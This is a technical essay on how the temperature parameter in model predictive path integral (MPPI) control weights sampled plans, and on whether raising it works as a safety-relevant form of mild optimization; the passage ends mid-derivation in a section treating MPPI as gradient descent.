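# The temperature of model predictive path integral (MPPI) control as a limit on optimization

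## How MPPI chooses actions and where its temperature enters

Model predictive path integral (MPPI) control is a planning method for robots and vehicles. A computer draws a large batch of random action sequences, predicts with a model where each would lead, assigns each a cost, and averages them with weights that fall exponentially as cost rises. It executes the start of the averaged sequence and then repeats the process, many times a second. A positive number called the temperature, written λ, sets how steeply the weights fall. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight goes to the few lowest-cost sequences. Raising the temperature spreads the weight more evenly, until the result is close to a plain average of all the sequences drawn.

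The temperature λ therefore controls how hard the planner optimizes, which raises the question of whether a higher temperature also makes the planner safer, and how much performance it loses. Mild optimization means pursuing an objective without searching for its extreme, so that errors in the objective do less harm. One design is the quantilizer, an agent that draws its action at random from the best fraction q of a trusted base distribution. MPPI's temperature came from control theory and was not meant to reduce this harm, so its resemblance to mild optimization does not by itself show that raising it makes a planner safer.

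### Sampling, weighting, replanning

MPPI is a form of model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control. The controller has a model that predicts the system's next state from its current state and an action. At every step, it looks for a good sequence of actions, or plan, over a fixed stretch of the future called the horizon. It executes only the first action, then measures the system's new state and plans again with the horizon moved one step forward. Planning the later actions helps the controller choose a first action that makes sense given what should follow.

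Model predictive control methods differ in how they search for a plan. Conventional solvers follow derivatives of the cost and the dynamics. Lei, Nešić and Pu (2026), in *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI*, note that these solvers can be sensitive to costs with many local minima and to abrupt events such as contact. A sampling method only needs to run the model forward and add up the cost, so it can use a cost that jumps, for instance when a car leaves the track. The crudest sampling method, random shooting, draws many plans, predicts the cost of each, and keeps the one with the lowest cost. Honda (2026), in the tutorial and survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, points out that the number of samples this needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the input.

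MPPI uses the same samples but keeps more of what they contain. In the version that Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, ran on a one-fifth-scale car, one round of planning goes roughly like this:

1. Take the current plan, a sequence of T actions, and make M copies of it, adding fresh Gaussian noise to every action in every copy.
2. Run each copy through the dynamics model from the present state. Add up the costs along the predicted trajectory and at its end. The total for copy m is its cost, S_m.
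3. Give each copy the weight w_m = exp(−S_m/λ) / Σ_j exp(−S_j/λ). The division makes the weights sum to one.
4. Average the M copies with these weights. The average is the new plan.
5. Send its first action to the actuators.
6. Shift the other T − 1 actions forward by one place, fill the empty slot at the end, and return to step 1 with a new measurement of the state.

The shift in the last step gives the next round a warm start from a plan that was good a moment ago. Only the centre of the sampling distribution carries over between rounds. Standard MPPI resets the covariance of the noise to its design value at every time step, according to *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026).

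The temperature appears only in step 3, although the costs in step 2 may include a penalty for large actions whose proper size, according to the theory below, also depends on λ. Williams and colleagues add a filter that smooths the averaged plan and a clamp that keeps actions within the actuators' limits. They rely on a graphics processor, which can simulate thousands of trajectories in parallel because none depends on another. Sampling 1,200 trajectories of 2.5 seconds each, 40 times a second, takes about 4.8 million evaluations of the vehicle model per second. They drove more than 1,700 laps of a dirt track this way, covering over 100 kilometres.

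*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (Patil, 2025) traces MPPI, and the "path integral" in its name, to the path integral formulation of quantum mechanics. Optimal control of a noisy system leads to a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation, which is usually impractical to solve directly when the state has many dimensions. By the Feynman-Kac theorem, the solution can be written as an expectation, over random trajectories, of an exponential of the cost. A computer can estimate this expectation by simulating trajectories and averaging. Patil credits Itami with the first Monte Carlo algorithm of this kind, in the early 2000s. The exponential weight therefore predates MPPI, and Williams and colleagues later derived the same weight without the differential equation.

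### Five plans at two temperatures

To see what λ does, suppose a car's planner has sampled five plans that begin with different steering angles and have predicted costs of 10, 11, 12, 15 and 20.

| Plan | Cost | First steering angle | Weight at λ = 1 | Weight at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8° | 0.662 | 0.270 |
| B | 11 | 6° | 0.244 | 0.245 |
| C | 12 | 4° | 0.090 | 0.221 |
| D | 15 | 0° | 0.004 | 0.164 |
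| E | 20 | −3° | 0.00003 | 0.099 |

Computing the weights at λ = 1 starts with subtracting the lowest cost from all five, which leaves 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Williams and colleagues do this in their code to keep the exponentials within the range the machine can represent. The subtraction doesn't change the weights, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The exponentials are then 1, 0.368, 0.135, 0.0067 and 0.00005. They sum to 1.510, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights in the column. At λ = 10 the exponents are a tenth as large, so the exponentials range only from 1 down to 0.368 and the weights are much more even.

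The car steers at 7.1° in the first case and 4.2° in the second. Plan A outweighs plan E by about 22,000 to 1 at the lower temperature and 2.7 to 1 at the higher. The temperature λ is the difference in cost at which one plan outweighs another by a factor of e, about 2.72.

A common summary of such weights is the effective sample size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals M when all M plans have equal weight and 1 when one plan has all the weight. The five plans give 2.0 at λ = 1 and 4.6 at λ = 10. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* divides the effective sample size by the number of samples, which here gives 0.40 and 0.91. When the effective sample size is near 1, the weighted average is noisy because it depends almost entirely on one sampled plan, and a new batch could give quite a different result.

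As λ approaches zero, plan A gets all the weight, so the car steers at 8° and MPPI becomes random shooting. The steering angle approaches 3° as λ grows without bound, because every plan's weight approaches one fifth regardless of its cost.

As λ → 0 with a finite batch of samples, MPPI picks the lowest-cost plan in the batch, which may not be the best possible plan. The limit reaches the true optimum only in the idealized case of infinitely many samples. Lei and colleagues prove that it does so if the cost has a unique global minimizer, plans far from that minimizer have clearly higher costs, and the sampling distribution puts some probability on every neighbourhood of the minimizer.

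### What the exponential weights minimize

Any function that falls with cost would favour low-cost plans, but the exponential is the one that solves a specific optimization problem, in which the planner trades low cost against staying close to a given distribution over plans.

Call that distribution the prior, P. In the usual setting it is the Gaussian from which the samples come (samples from some other distribution require an extra correction factor in the weights). The problem needs a measure of how far another distribution R has moved away from P, and the standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For any single plan, form the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the plan is under R than under P. Take its natural logarithm. Then average over plans drawn from R:

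KL(R‖P) = E_R[log(R/P)].

The divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If P spreads its probability evenly over five plans and R puts all of its probability on one of them, R assigns that plan 5 times the probability P does, and the divergence is log 5, or 1.61 nats. If R keeps only plans that hold half of P's probability, in the same proportions, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, and the divergence is infinite if R assigns any probability to plans that P excludes.

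When two Gaussians have the same spread and different centres, the divergence between them is half the squared distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations. Moving one action's centre by one standard deviation gives a divergence of half a nat, and moving it by two gives two nats. If the noise is independent from step to step, the divergences add up over the plan. With a prior centred on doing nothing, the total is the familiar quadratic penalty on large actions, which is why Williams and colleagues can treat the divergence as a control cost.

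The problem is then to choose R so as to make

E_R[S] + λ KL(R‖P)

as small as possible. The first term is the expected cost of a plan drawn from R. The second charges λ units of cost for every nat of departure from the prior, so λ is an exchange rate. At λ = 1, a further nat of departure is worth having if it lowers the expected cost by more than one unit.

The solution takes three lines. Let Z = E_P[exp(−S/λ)], the average of the exponential weight under the prior, and define the tilted distribution

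Q = P exp(−S/λ) / Z.

This is the prior with every plan reweighted by the exponential and the total scaled back to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives S = −λ log(Q/P) − λ log Z. Put that in place of S in the objective, and the terms in P cancel:

E_R[S] + λ KL(R‖P) = λ KL(R‖Q) − λ log Z.

The last term does not depend on R. The term before it is never negative and is zero only when R equals Q. So Q is the unique minimizer, and the minimum is −λ log Z, called the free energy. Williams and colleagues reach the same result by using Jensen's inequality to show that the free energy is a lower bound, then checking that Q attains it. (Their definition of free energy omits the factor −λ, which they put back when they state the bound.) Honda instead sets a derivative to zero, using a Lagrange multiplier. Honda also notes that a similar expression appears in Direct Preference Optimization,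 a method for training language models on people's preferences.

The five plans make the trade visible. Treat them as the whole prior, each with probability one fifth, and compare four ways of distributing the weight:

| Weights | Expected cost | KL from equal weights (nats) | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on plan A | 10.00 | 1.61 | 11.61 | 26.09 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 10.45 | 0.75 | **11.20** | 17.96 |
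| Exponential, λ = 10 | 12.50 | 0.05 | 12.55 | **13.02** |
| Equal | 13.60 | 0 | 13.60 | 13.60 |

Each set of exponential weights has the lowest total at its own temperature, as it must, and those two totals (in bold) are the free energies. At λ = 1, putting all the weight on plan A would reduce the expected cost by another 0.45 but add 0.86 nats, and each nat adds 1 to the total, so the total would rise. At λ = 10, each nat adds 10, so most of the possible reduction in expected cost would be outweighed by the added nats, and the best weights stay close to the prior. As λ goes from zero to infinity, the free energy rises from the lowest cost, 10, to the plain average, 13.6.

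The temperature λ sets how much cost the planner must save to justify each additional nat of divergence from its prior. It does not fix the total divergence, which also depends on how much cost the planner can save by moving away from the prior. At λ = 1, a planner will go further from its prior for a saving of 50 than for a saving of 5.

Q is a distribution over plans, but the car's actuators need a single action, so MPPI approximates Q by a Gaussian of fixed covariance and chooses the centre that minimizes KL(Q‖Gaussian). This is a least-squares problem, and with no constraints on the actions, its solution is the mean of Q. Because Q is the prior reweighted, its mean is a weighted average over the prior, which step 4 of the algorithm estimates from M draws. Honda counts this among MPPI's main attractions, because one round of sampling and averaging finds the best centre without iteration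 or a step size to tune.

Lei and colleagues state as a lemma that, as the number of samples grows, the MPPI plan converges to the mean of the distribution that minimizes expected cost plus λ times the KL divergence. They caution that this mean need not itself be a plan of minimal cost. A finite batch also introduces sampling error. On a simulated four-joint arm, with λ held at 7 and the batch growing from 500 plans to 50,000, they found that this error shrank roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error took about four times as many samples. Lower temperatures generally increased the error.

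### Names and units

Papers on MPPI use the word "temperature" inconsistently. In statistical physics, the temperature divides the energy and the inverse temperature multiplies it. In MPPI, λ divides the cost, so it acts as a temperature, and Honda calls it one. But Williams and colleagues call the same λ the "inverse temperature", and *Parameter-Robust MPPI for Safe Online Learning of Unknown Parameters* (2026) still uses that name for the number that divides its cost, which it writes as β. This naming can reverse the meaning of a sentence. When Williams and colleagues warn that raising the temperature too high leads the algorithm to reject most trajectories, they are describing what happens when λ is lowered.

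Other work multiplies the cost by a parameter instead of dividing it by λ. *Sampling at Scale* (2026) uses the weight exp(−αJ), where J is the cost, so α is 1/λ and a large α concentrates the weight on the lowest-cost samples. Whichever letter a paper uses (α, β or κ), the reader needs to check whether the parameter multiplies or divides the cost.

A second trap matters more for any argument about safety. Cost and temperature enter the weights only through the ratio S/λ. Multiply every cost by a constant c, and the weight becomes exp(−cS/λ), which is exactly what the old costs would give at a temperature of λ/c. If the five plans had costs of 100, 110, 120, 150 and 200, then λ = 10 would produce the weights that the table lists under λ = 1. An engineer who restates a distance penalty in centimetres instead of metres, and leaves λ alone, has made the planner a hundred times colder if that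 penalty is the whole cost. (Adding a constant to every cost, by contrast, changes nothing, which is why the subtraction in the worked example was harmless.)

Whether a value of λ is low or high therefore depends on the spread of costs among the sampled plans. Lei and colleagues run their simulated arm at λ = 0.1 in one experiment and λ = 7 in another, and sweep from 0.00001 to 100 in a third. A value that is low for their arm could be high for a different robot with a different cost function.

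That spread also changes from moment to moment on a single machine. Suppose plans D and E now run into an obstacle, and the cost function adds 1,000 for a collision. With λ still at 10, their weights drop to practically nothing, the other three plans share the total almost evenly, and the effective sample size falls from 4.6 to 3.0. Honda reports that in many works people tune a fixed λ by hand for each application, though some methods adjust it during operation. With a fixed λ, a given difference in cost always produces the same ratio of weights, but how strongly MPPI favors the cheapest plans depends on the scene.

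### The cross-entropy method and planning inside learned models

MPPI's closest relative is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which replaces the smooth weight with a cut-off. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for a robot planner. The planner samples N plans from a Gaussian, predicts the cost of each, and keeps the K plans with the lowest predicted costs, usually called the elites. It refits the Gaussian's mean and covariance to the elites, then samples again, repeating for a fixed number of iterations or until it succeeds. It then executes the first few actions and replans. Keeping two of the five plans above would give A and B a weight of one half each, for a steering angle of 7° and an effective sample size of exactly 2, close to MPPI at λ = 1. The elite fraction K/N plays the role of λ, but unlike MPPI, CEM uses only the ranking of the costs, so multiplying them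 all by a constant has no effect on it. CEM also refits the spread of its samples, while standard MPPI keeps it fixed. The driving planner in *SAFER* (2026) is a hybrid that keeps the 16 candidates with the best scores, weights them exponentially, and executes their weighted mean.

Williams and colleagues planned with a model of a vehicle's dynamics. Much current work uses a world model, a neural network trained on recorded data to predict the results of actions. A latent world model makes these predictions in a compressed space rather than in pixels. Its encoder turns a camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and its predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The user gives the goal as an image. The planner encodes it, runs each candidate plan through the predictor, and sets the plan's cost to the distance between the predicted final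 latent state and the goal's latent state.

Three such models recur in this literature. DINO-WM uses a frozen, general-purpose image encoder and trains only the predictor. V-JEPA 2-AC, described in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), adds a predictor of about 300 million parameters to a frozen video encoder. The predictor was trained on less than 62 hours of unlabelled video of a robot arm, and the model then controlled arms in two laboratories that were not in that data. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. Its model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and plans up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained encoders.

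All three use CEM as their main planner. V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates 800 samples in each of 10 refinement steps and takes 16 seconds to choose one action. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports DINO-WM's released settings for Push-T, a benchmark in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a goal pose, as 300 samples, 30 elites and 30 iterations, or 9,000 simulated plans per round. MPPI can take the place of CEM in such planners. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (2026) runs it inside LeWM as one of several alternatives to CEM, and *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives MPPI and CEM the same budget of 9,000 simulated plans per decision. *RoboJEPA* (2026) calls the two methods "the workhorses" of high-dimensional action search. In these planners, the cost S is a distance between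 two outputs of a network, and a plan can have a low cost because it leads to the goal or because the predictor is wrong about where it leads.

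## The view that temperature sets how far a plan may depart from the prior

An MPPI planner incurs a penalty of λ for every nat of divergence from its prior, so it will pass up some reductions in cost to stay close to the prior. One can read this penalty as a built-in limit on optimization, because an operator can raise λ to make the planner optimize its cost function less aggressively, without adding a separate safety mechanism. The best support for this reading comes from the older theory behind MPPI, in which the noise in the system and the penalty on control effort determine λ, rather than an operator choosing it.

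### Noise and control in one channel

Kappen (2005), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, considers a system whose state x changes over a short time dt by

dx = (b(x, t) + u) dt + dξ.

Here b describes how the system moves without control or noise, u is the control, and dξ is random noise with variance ν per unit of time. The total cost is ½Ru² per unit of time for control effort, plus costs that depend on the states the system passes through and its final state. The state costs and b can take any form, but the control must enter the dynamics linearly, have a cost proportional to its square, and push the state in the same directions as the noise.

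To find the best control, Kappen works with the cost-to-go J(x, t), the lowest expected cost still to come from state x at time t. The controller should push downhill on J, with u = −J′/R, where the prime is the slope in x. Putting this into the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation leaves an awkward term, −(J′)²/2R, which makes the equation nonlinear. Kappen substitutes J = −λ log ψ. The awkward term becomes −(λ²/2R)(ψ′/ψ)², while the noise term ½νJ″ now yields, among other things, +(λν/2)(ψ′/ψ)². The two cancel when

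λ = νR,

and only then. What remains is linear in ψ, and its solution is an average of exp(−S/λ) over the random paths of the uncontrolled system.

In several dimensions, with control and noise in the same coordinates, the condition becomes Σ = λR⁻¹, where Σ is the noise covariance and R is now a matrix of penalties on control effort. Some λ always satisfies the condition in one dimension, but in more than one it restricts which Σ and R can be used together. The penalty must be low in directions where noise is large and high where noise is small, and a direction with no noise allows no control.

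λ is a property of the machine and its surroundings, equal to the variance ν of the random disturbances multiplied by the weight R on control effort. Applying a control u for one unit of time shifts the mean of the noise by u, which gives a KL divergence of u²/2ν nats from the uncontrolled process. Multiplying this by λ gives ½Ru², exactly the penalty on effort, so the divergence term adds no further restraint. Gómez, Thijssen and colleagues (2015) state in *Real-Time Stochastic Optimal Control for Multi-agent Quadrotor Systems* that a higher λ gives optimal solutions closer to the uncontrolled process, and the view rests on this consequence.

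### The drunken spider and the late choice

Kappen illustrates the theory with a spider walking home from a bar. A lake lies in the way, with a narrow bridge across it. A sober spider should take the bridge because it is shorter. A drunk spider sways at random and would probably fall off the bridge, so it should walk around the lake.

In the simulation, the spider moves forward at constant speed and steers only sideways. The bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes 4 units of time to cross, and the lake ends 6 units to one side. R is 1, so λ equals ν. Over the length of the bridge, a spider that didn't steer would drift sideways with a standard deviation of about 0.06 at ν = 0.001 and about 0.63, three times the width of the bridge, at ν = 0.1. Kappen estimated the cost-to-go from 1,000 sampled paths for each starting point. With little noise, the best path is the shortest one. With more noise,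 a spider on the bridge drowns with probability close to one, and the paths that survive go around the lake. The starting point with the lowest cost-to-go also moves far enough from the edge of the lake that the spider is unlikely to fall in from that side.

Gómez and colleagues reproduce this with a simulated quadrotor that has to reach a target while avoiding a building. It takes the short route when there is no noise but flies around the building when noise is added. In *Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control in Cluttered Environment* (2016), a quadrotor can take a narrow passage or a wide one. As noise increases, collisions in the narrow passage become more frequent, so the controller sends the quadrotor through the wide one.

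This looks a lot like mild optimization. Crossing the bridge has the lowest nominal cost but leaves little margin for error, and the controller stops choosing it at a higher λ.

A second effect concerns when to choose. Kappen considers a particle that must pass through one of two tiny slits, at +1 and −1, with a time T left before it reaches them. The optimal control is

u = (tanh(x/νT) − x) / T.

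With ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5, halfway to the upper slit, the formula gives −0.13 at T = 2, so the controller steers back towards the middle. At T = 0.5 it gives +0.52, so the controller steers towards the slit. A controller that ignored the noise would already steer towards the slit at T = 2, with a strength of 0.25. Kappen calls the change at T = 1/ν symmetry breaking, after the physics of phase transitions. Far from the slits, the noise is likely to carry the particle near one of them without any steering, so early steering would be wasted. Honda describes the same delay in a robot approaching an obstacle, where the left and right routes keep nearly equal probability until the robot is fairly close.

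Both examples show effects of noise, though, and an MPPI operator can change λ without changing the noise. The formula for the slits contains ν but not R, so the noise alone sets the moment of choice. In *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012) varied the temperature while holding the noise fixed and found that the choice between two targets still came at the same time. Likewise, the spider drowns because noise makes it sway. In Kappen's theory, λ rises with the noise if the weight on control effort is fixed. Raising λ alone in MPPI doesn't make the spider sway more, but it does weaken the deterrent effect of the lake if drowning has a finite penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, a path through the lake loses practically all its weight at λ = 10, but its weight falls only by a factor of 2.7 at λ = 1,000.

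### From a property of the world to a setting

The use of λ as a tunable parameter began with the identity between the free energy and the lowest total of expected cost and KL penalty, which Patil credits to Boué and Dupuis (1998) and to Theodorou and Todorov (2012). Arslan, Theodorou and Tsiotras (2014) review the argument in *Information-Theoretic Stochastic Optimal Control via Incremental Sampling-based Algorithms*. The free energy is a lower bound on that total for any prior and any positive λ. Deriving this bound does not require the principle of optimality, the rule that every remaining part of an optimal course of action must itself be optimal. Arslan and colleagues then show that the free energy satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation in systems whose noise variance is proportional to λ, where λ is still tied to the noise.

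Williams and colleagues drop that link. Their derivation requires only that the cost and the dynamics be measurable functions, a very weak condition. Kappen's theory requires control to enter the dynamics linearly, which excludes ground vehicles and many neural networks, the two kinds of system that researchers in this field most want to control. Σ now describes the noise that the planner adds to its sampled plans. It may represent actuator errors, or the designer may enlarge it to encourage exploration. The old condition still holds, as R = λΣ⁻¹, but now the choice of λ and Σ determines R, the weight on control effort.

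Even that was inconvenient on the car, because lowering λ to make the weights more selective also reduced the penalty on large actions. Williams and colleagues therefore move the centre of the prior some fraction a of the way from zero towards the current plan, which changes the weight of the penalty from λ to λ(1 − a). The penalty applies to any action when a = 0 and only to changes from the current plan when a = 1. Once a is above zero, λ no longer determines how far a plan may depart from doing nothing.

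*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) makes the most ambitious case for λ as a limit on optimization. Bounded rationality is decision-making with limited time, memory or computation. The paper's agent draws options at random from its prior and accepts each one with probability exp(−(S − S_min)/λ), which falls exponentially as the option's cost S rises above the lowest attainable cost S_min. The agent stops at the first option it accepts, and that option is distributed exactly according to the tilted distribution Q.

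The temperature then limits how many plans the agent draws. For the five steering plans of the previous section, the agent needs 3.3 draws on average at λ = 1 and 1.4 at λ = 10. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among a million policies and found that the number inspected rose roughly in proportion to 1/λ, while the gain in utility from each further increase shrank. Adding policies makes no difference if the proportions of good and bad ones stay the same. Ortega and colleagues call 1/λ the degree of rationality and describe it as the exchange rate between utility and information.

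This view rests on the openly stated assumption that one parameter can stand for every limit on the agent's resources. The distribution Q carries over to MPPI, but the limit on effort does not, because MPPI simulates the same batch of plans at every temperature and a higher λ does not reduce computation.

Honda presents the view as tuning advice, without measurements. A smaller λ makes the planner seek low cost more aggressively, which can improve performance but may make it less robust to disturbances. A larger λ can improve robustness but may make the planner overly conservative. "Conservative" here means only "close to the prior", so for a fast-moving car whose prior is centred on its last plan, the conservative choice is to continue with that plan.

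### A gamble at several temperatures

A planner that copes with disturbances must do something sensible about chance, so risk is a fair test of the view. Suppose the model contains random events, and the planner simulates each plan many times with different luck and weights every run by exp(−S/λ). A plan's total weight is then the average of those exponentials. That is the weight a plan with the certain cost

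F = −λ log E[exp(−S/λ)]

would have. When λ is large compared with the spread of outcomes, F is roughly the mean cost minus the variance divided by 2λ. Variance counts in a plan's favour, and counts for more as λ falls.

Suppose plan A always costs 10, and plan B costs 0 or 30 with equal probability. B's mean cost is 15, so a planner that minimizes expected cost should choose A. The table gives B's score F and A's share of the weight when the prior assigns both plans equal probability. The last column shows A's share if the planner averages each plan's outcomes before applying the exponential.

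| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Weight on A | Weight on A, outcomes averaged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 3.5 | 21% | 73% |
| 20.8 | 10 | 10.0 | 50% | 56% |
| 43 | 10 | 12.4 | 51.4% | 52.9% |
| 100 | 10 | 13.9 | 51.0% | 51.2% |

At λ = 5, the planner puts most of its weight on B, the gamble. (The variance formula is useless at this temperature because it gives −7.5, which is lower than any cost B can have.) At λ = 100, B's score is close to its true mean, and the planner gives A more weight.

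A temperature high enough to remove the planner's bias towards risky plans also removes most of its ability to distinguish between plans. The weight on A, shown in the fourth column, peaks at 51.4% near λ = 43 and then falls back towards one half. Averaging first works much better, giving A 73% of the weight at λ = 5 and 99% at λ = 1, so the planner can be selective without favouring risky plans.

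The fault therefore lies in where the average is taken, and a planner can avoid it at any temperature. Honda's formulation avoids it by defining the cost of a plan as an expectation over the states that may follow. The problem does not arise in this form in the version of Williams and colleagues, because their model gives one trajectory for each sequence of inputs. *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) offers a more general remedy. It gives every node of a decision tree its own parameter, so the agent's choices and chance events can have different temperatures. At a chance node, 1/λ = 0 gives the plain average, large positive values approach the best case, and large negative values approach the worst case.

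### When the optimism is justified

Kappen's solution also puts randomness inside the exponential, yet it minimizes the plain expected cost, with no bonus for variance.

B's score at λ = 5 shows how both can be true. By the KL identity, the score of 3.45 is the sum of an expected cost and a penalty for diverging from the prior, both calculated as if the coin fell the good way 99.75% of the time. With those odds, the expected cost is 0.07, and the divergence is 0.68 nats, which adds a penalty of 3.38.

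When the randomness is steering noise, a controller can change the probabilities of the outcomes by observing the disturbance as it develops and counteracting it when it is unfavorable. Under the condition λ = νR, the control cost is λ per nat of KL divergence from the prior, so the free energy equals the controller's expected total cost, including control effort. Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, prove that in this class of problems the exponential average gives both the exact cost-to-go and the exact optimal control in every state.

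The proof concerns a closed-loop controller, whose action depends on the current state. A fixed sequence of actions cannot react to a gust that occurs after planning. Gómez and colleagues note that the formula for later times averages over the states the system might be in by then, so the full sequence does not depend on which state the system actually reaches. Replanning from each new measurement fixes this, because only the control for the present state has to be right. With an accurate model, enough samples and very short time steps, a replanning controller in Kappen's class is risk-neutral and optimal.

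Outside that class, the optimism can be an artefact. If B's outcome depends on whether another driver brakes, steering cannot influence it, and the 99.75% is unfounded. Something similar happens if the penalty per nat differs from the true penalty on control, or if the machine carries out a whole plan without taking new observations.

### Risk as a separate setting

van den Broek and colleagues put the attitude to risk into the objective. Their controller minimizes (1/θ) log E[exp(θC)], where C is the total cost including effort. For small θ this is about the mean plus θ/2 times the variance. A negative θ makes the controller seek risk, a positive one makes it avoid risk, and θ = 0 is the ordinary risk-neutral problem. With λ₀ = νR as the temperature that the noise and the price of effort dictate, the solution is again an exponential average over uncontrolled paths, now at the temperature

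λ_θ = λ₀ / (1 − λ₀θ).

The controller is risk-seeking at temperatures below λ₀ and cautious at temperatures above it. At θ = 1/λ₀ the temperature becomes infinite, and beyond that it is negative, so high-cost paths get the larger weights and the controller steers away from them.

In one test of this idea, a particle starts on the border between a target with cost −10 and a threat with cost +10, each 0.1 wide. The test was run 1,000 times at each of four values of θ, from −1 to 3. At higher θ, the most common total cost was higher, but very high costs were rarer. One would want that trade-off from a safety setting, but it fails at extreme values of θ, where the optimal control is generally zero. Extreme optimism assumes that noise alone will produce the best outcome, and extreme pessimism assumes that no control can prevent the worst.

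A higher temperature does not always make an MPPI planner more careful. The risk-sensitive controller multiplies its weighted average of the noise by λ_θ/λ₀, and MPPI has no such factor. This difference reverses the effect of raising λ in a simple case that van den Broek and colleagues solve exactly, in which a quadratic final cost draws a particle to a target. With every constant set to 1, the target one unit away and one unit of time left, both controllers push with strength 0.5 at λ = 1. At λ = 2 the risk-averse controller pushes harder, at 0.67, to bring the particle closer to the target early in case the later noise is unfavorable. The MPPI average falls to 0.33, because doubling λ with the same noise doubles the penalty on effort. Raising λ in MPPI therefore gives gentler control, which makes the planner less safe where safety depends on acting firmly.

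## The view that temperature is only a setting of the numerical search

Kappen's drunken spider sways at random, and no controller can remove that noise. Many MPPI planners use models without such noise. The latent world models described earlier and the vehicle model that Williams and colleagues used both predict a single outcome for each plan. The planner itself adds random variation to try out different plans. If this noise is only a means of searching, then λ may be too, and its effect on the executed action would be an error, much like the error that a coarse grid causes in a simulation.

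The best argument for this view is a theorem that Homburger, Messerer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings*. They observe that people often apply MPPI to deterministic problems without asking how far its solution is from the optimum.

### Shrinking the noise and the temperature together

Let J be the total cost of a plan in a deterministic system, the sum of the state cost S and a quadratic penalty on control effort with weight R. Homburger and colleagues multiply both λ and the noise covariance Σ by β², then let β shrink towards zero. Because R = λΣ⁻¹, this scaling leaves R unchanged. Lowering λ alone would reduce the penalty on control effort, an inconvenience Williams and colleagues met on their car. *Adaptive MPPI with Online Disturbance Covariance Estimation* (2026) warns that changing the covariance while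 holding R fixed also alters the effective control penalty, along with the controller's risk sensitivity.

With a prior centred on doing nothing, the tilted distribution becomes

Q(U) ∝ exp(−J(U) / β²λ).

The quadratic exponent of the Gaussian prior is now the effort penalty inside J, and β appears only in the divisor. As β shrinks, Q narrows around the lowest point of J, so the MPPI plan, which is the mean of Q, converges to the true optimum. Homburger and colleagues prove that the error in the controls is of order β² and the excess cost is of order β⁴, so once β is small, halving it divides the error by about 4 and the excess cost by about 16.

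A problem with a single action u shows why. Close to its minimum, J is nearly a parabola. If it were exactly a parabola, Q would be a symmetric bell centred on the minimum, and its mean would be correct at any width. The error comes from the asymmetry of J. If J rises more slowly to the left of the minimum than to the right, Q puts more weight on the left and its mean shifts that way. With a the second derivative of J at the minimum and c the third, the displacement is roughly −cβ²λ/2a². The excess cost grows with the square of the displacement, because the slope of J is zero at the minimum, so it scales as β⁴.

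Homburger and colleagues illustrate the result with a quartic cost that has its global minimum, 0, at u = 0. It also has a local minimum of ¼ at u = −½, and between the two the cost rises to about 2. These values fix the cost as J = 123u² + 484u³ + 480u⁴. Starting from λ = 0.25, the approximate results are:

| β | β²λ | Share of Q in the wrong valley | MPPI action | Cost of that action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
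| 1 | 0.25 | 27% | −0.14 | 1.3 |
| 1/2 | 0.0625 | 1.8% | −0.011 | 0.014 |
| 1/4 | 0.0156 | practically none | −0.00038 | 0.000018 |
| 1/8 | 0.0039 | practically none | −0.000094 | 0.0000011 |

At β = 1, the average is on the slope between the valleys and has a higher cost than the bottom of either. By β = 1/4, the wrong valley has a negligible effect on the average, and the last two rows show the predicted factors of 4 and 16.

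Lopsidedness moves the action towards whichever side has the gentler slope. That side may be no safer and no closer to the prior, so this error is not a form of caution. The pull towards the prior remains at β = 0, because it is now the effort penalty in J, and its strength depends on the ratio of λ to Σ. An operator who wants plans to stay near the prior can therefore keep the effort penalty high and still remove the error.

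The theorem assumes a smooth cost, no constraints, a unique global minimum with positive curvature, and an exact average rather than one estimated from a finite batch of samples. A collision penalty that jumps at the edge of an obstacle makes the cost non-smooth, so the rates need not hold with such a penalty.

A second example in the same work limits the view further. It uses a two-step horizon and ten iterations, halving β² after each, so the last iteration runs at 1/512 of the starting temperature. The plans converge to the deterministic optimum. But when the system belongs to Kappen's class and the noise is real, ordinary MPPI already solves the stochastic problem without shrinking β², and that problem has a different solution. The difference between the two solutions is an error only if the noise exists only in the planner.

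### The update as a gradient step

Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, treat λ as part of an optimization algorithm without shrinking it. They make the centre μ of the sampling Gaussian the variable and study the free energy as a function of it:

F(μ) = −λ log E[exp(−S(u)/λ)], with u drawn from N(μ, Σ).

Plans that violate a constraint get zero weight. Let m(μ) be the weighted average that MPPI computes when it samples around μ. The gradient of F is −λΣ⁻¹(m(μ) − μ), so replacing μ with m(μ), as MPPI does, is the same as

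μ ← μ − η (Σ/λ) ∇F(μ), with η = 1.

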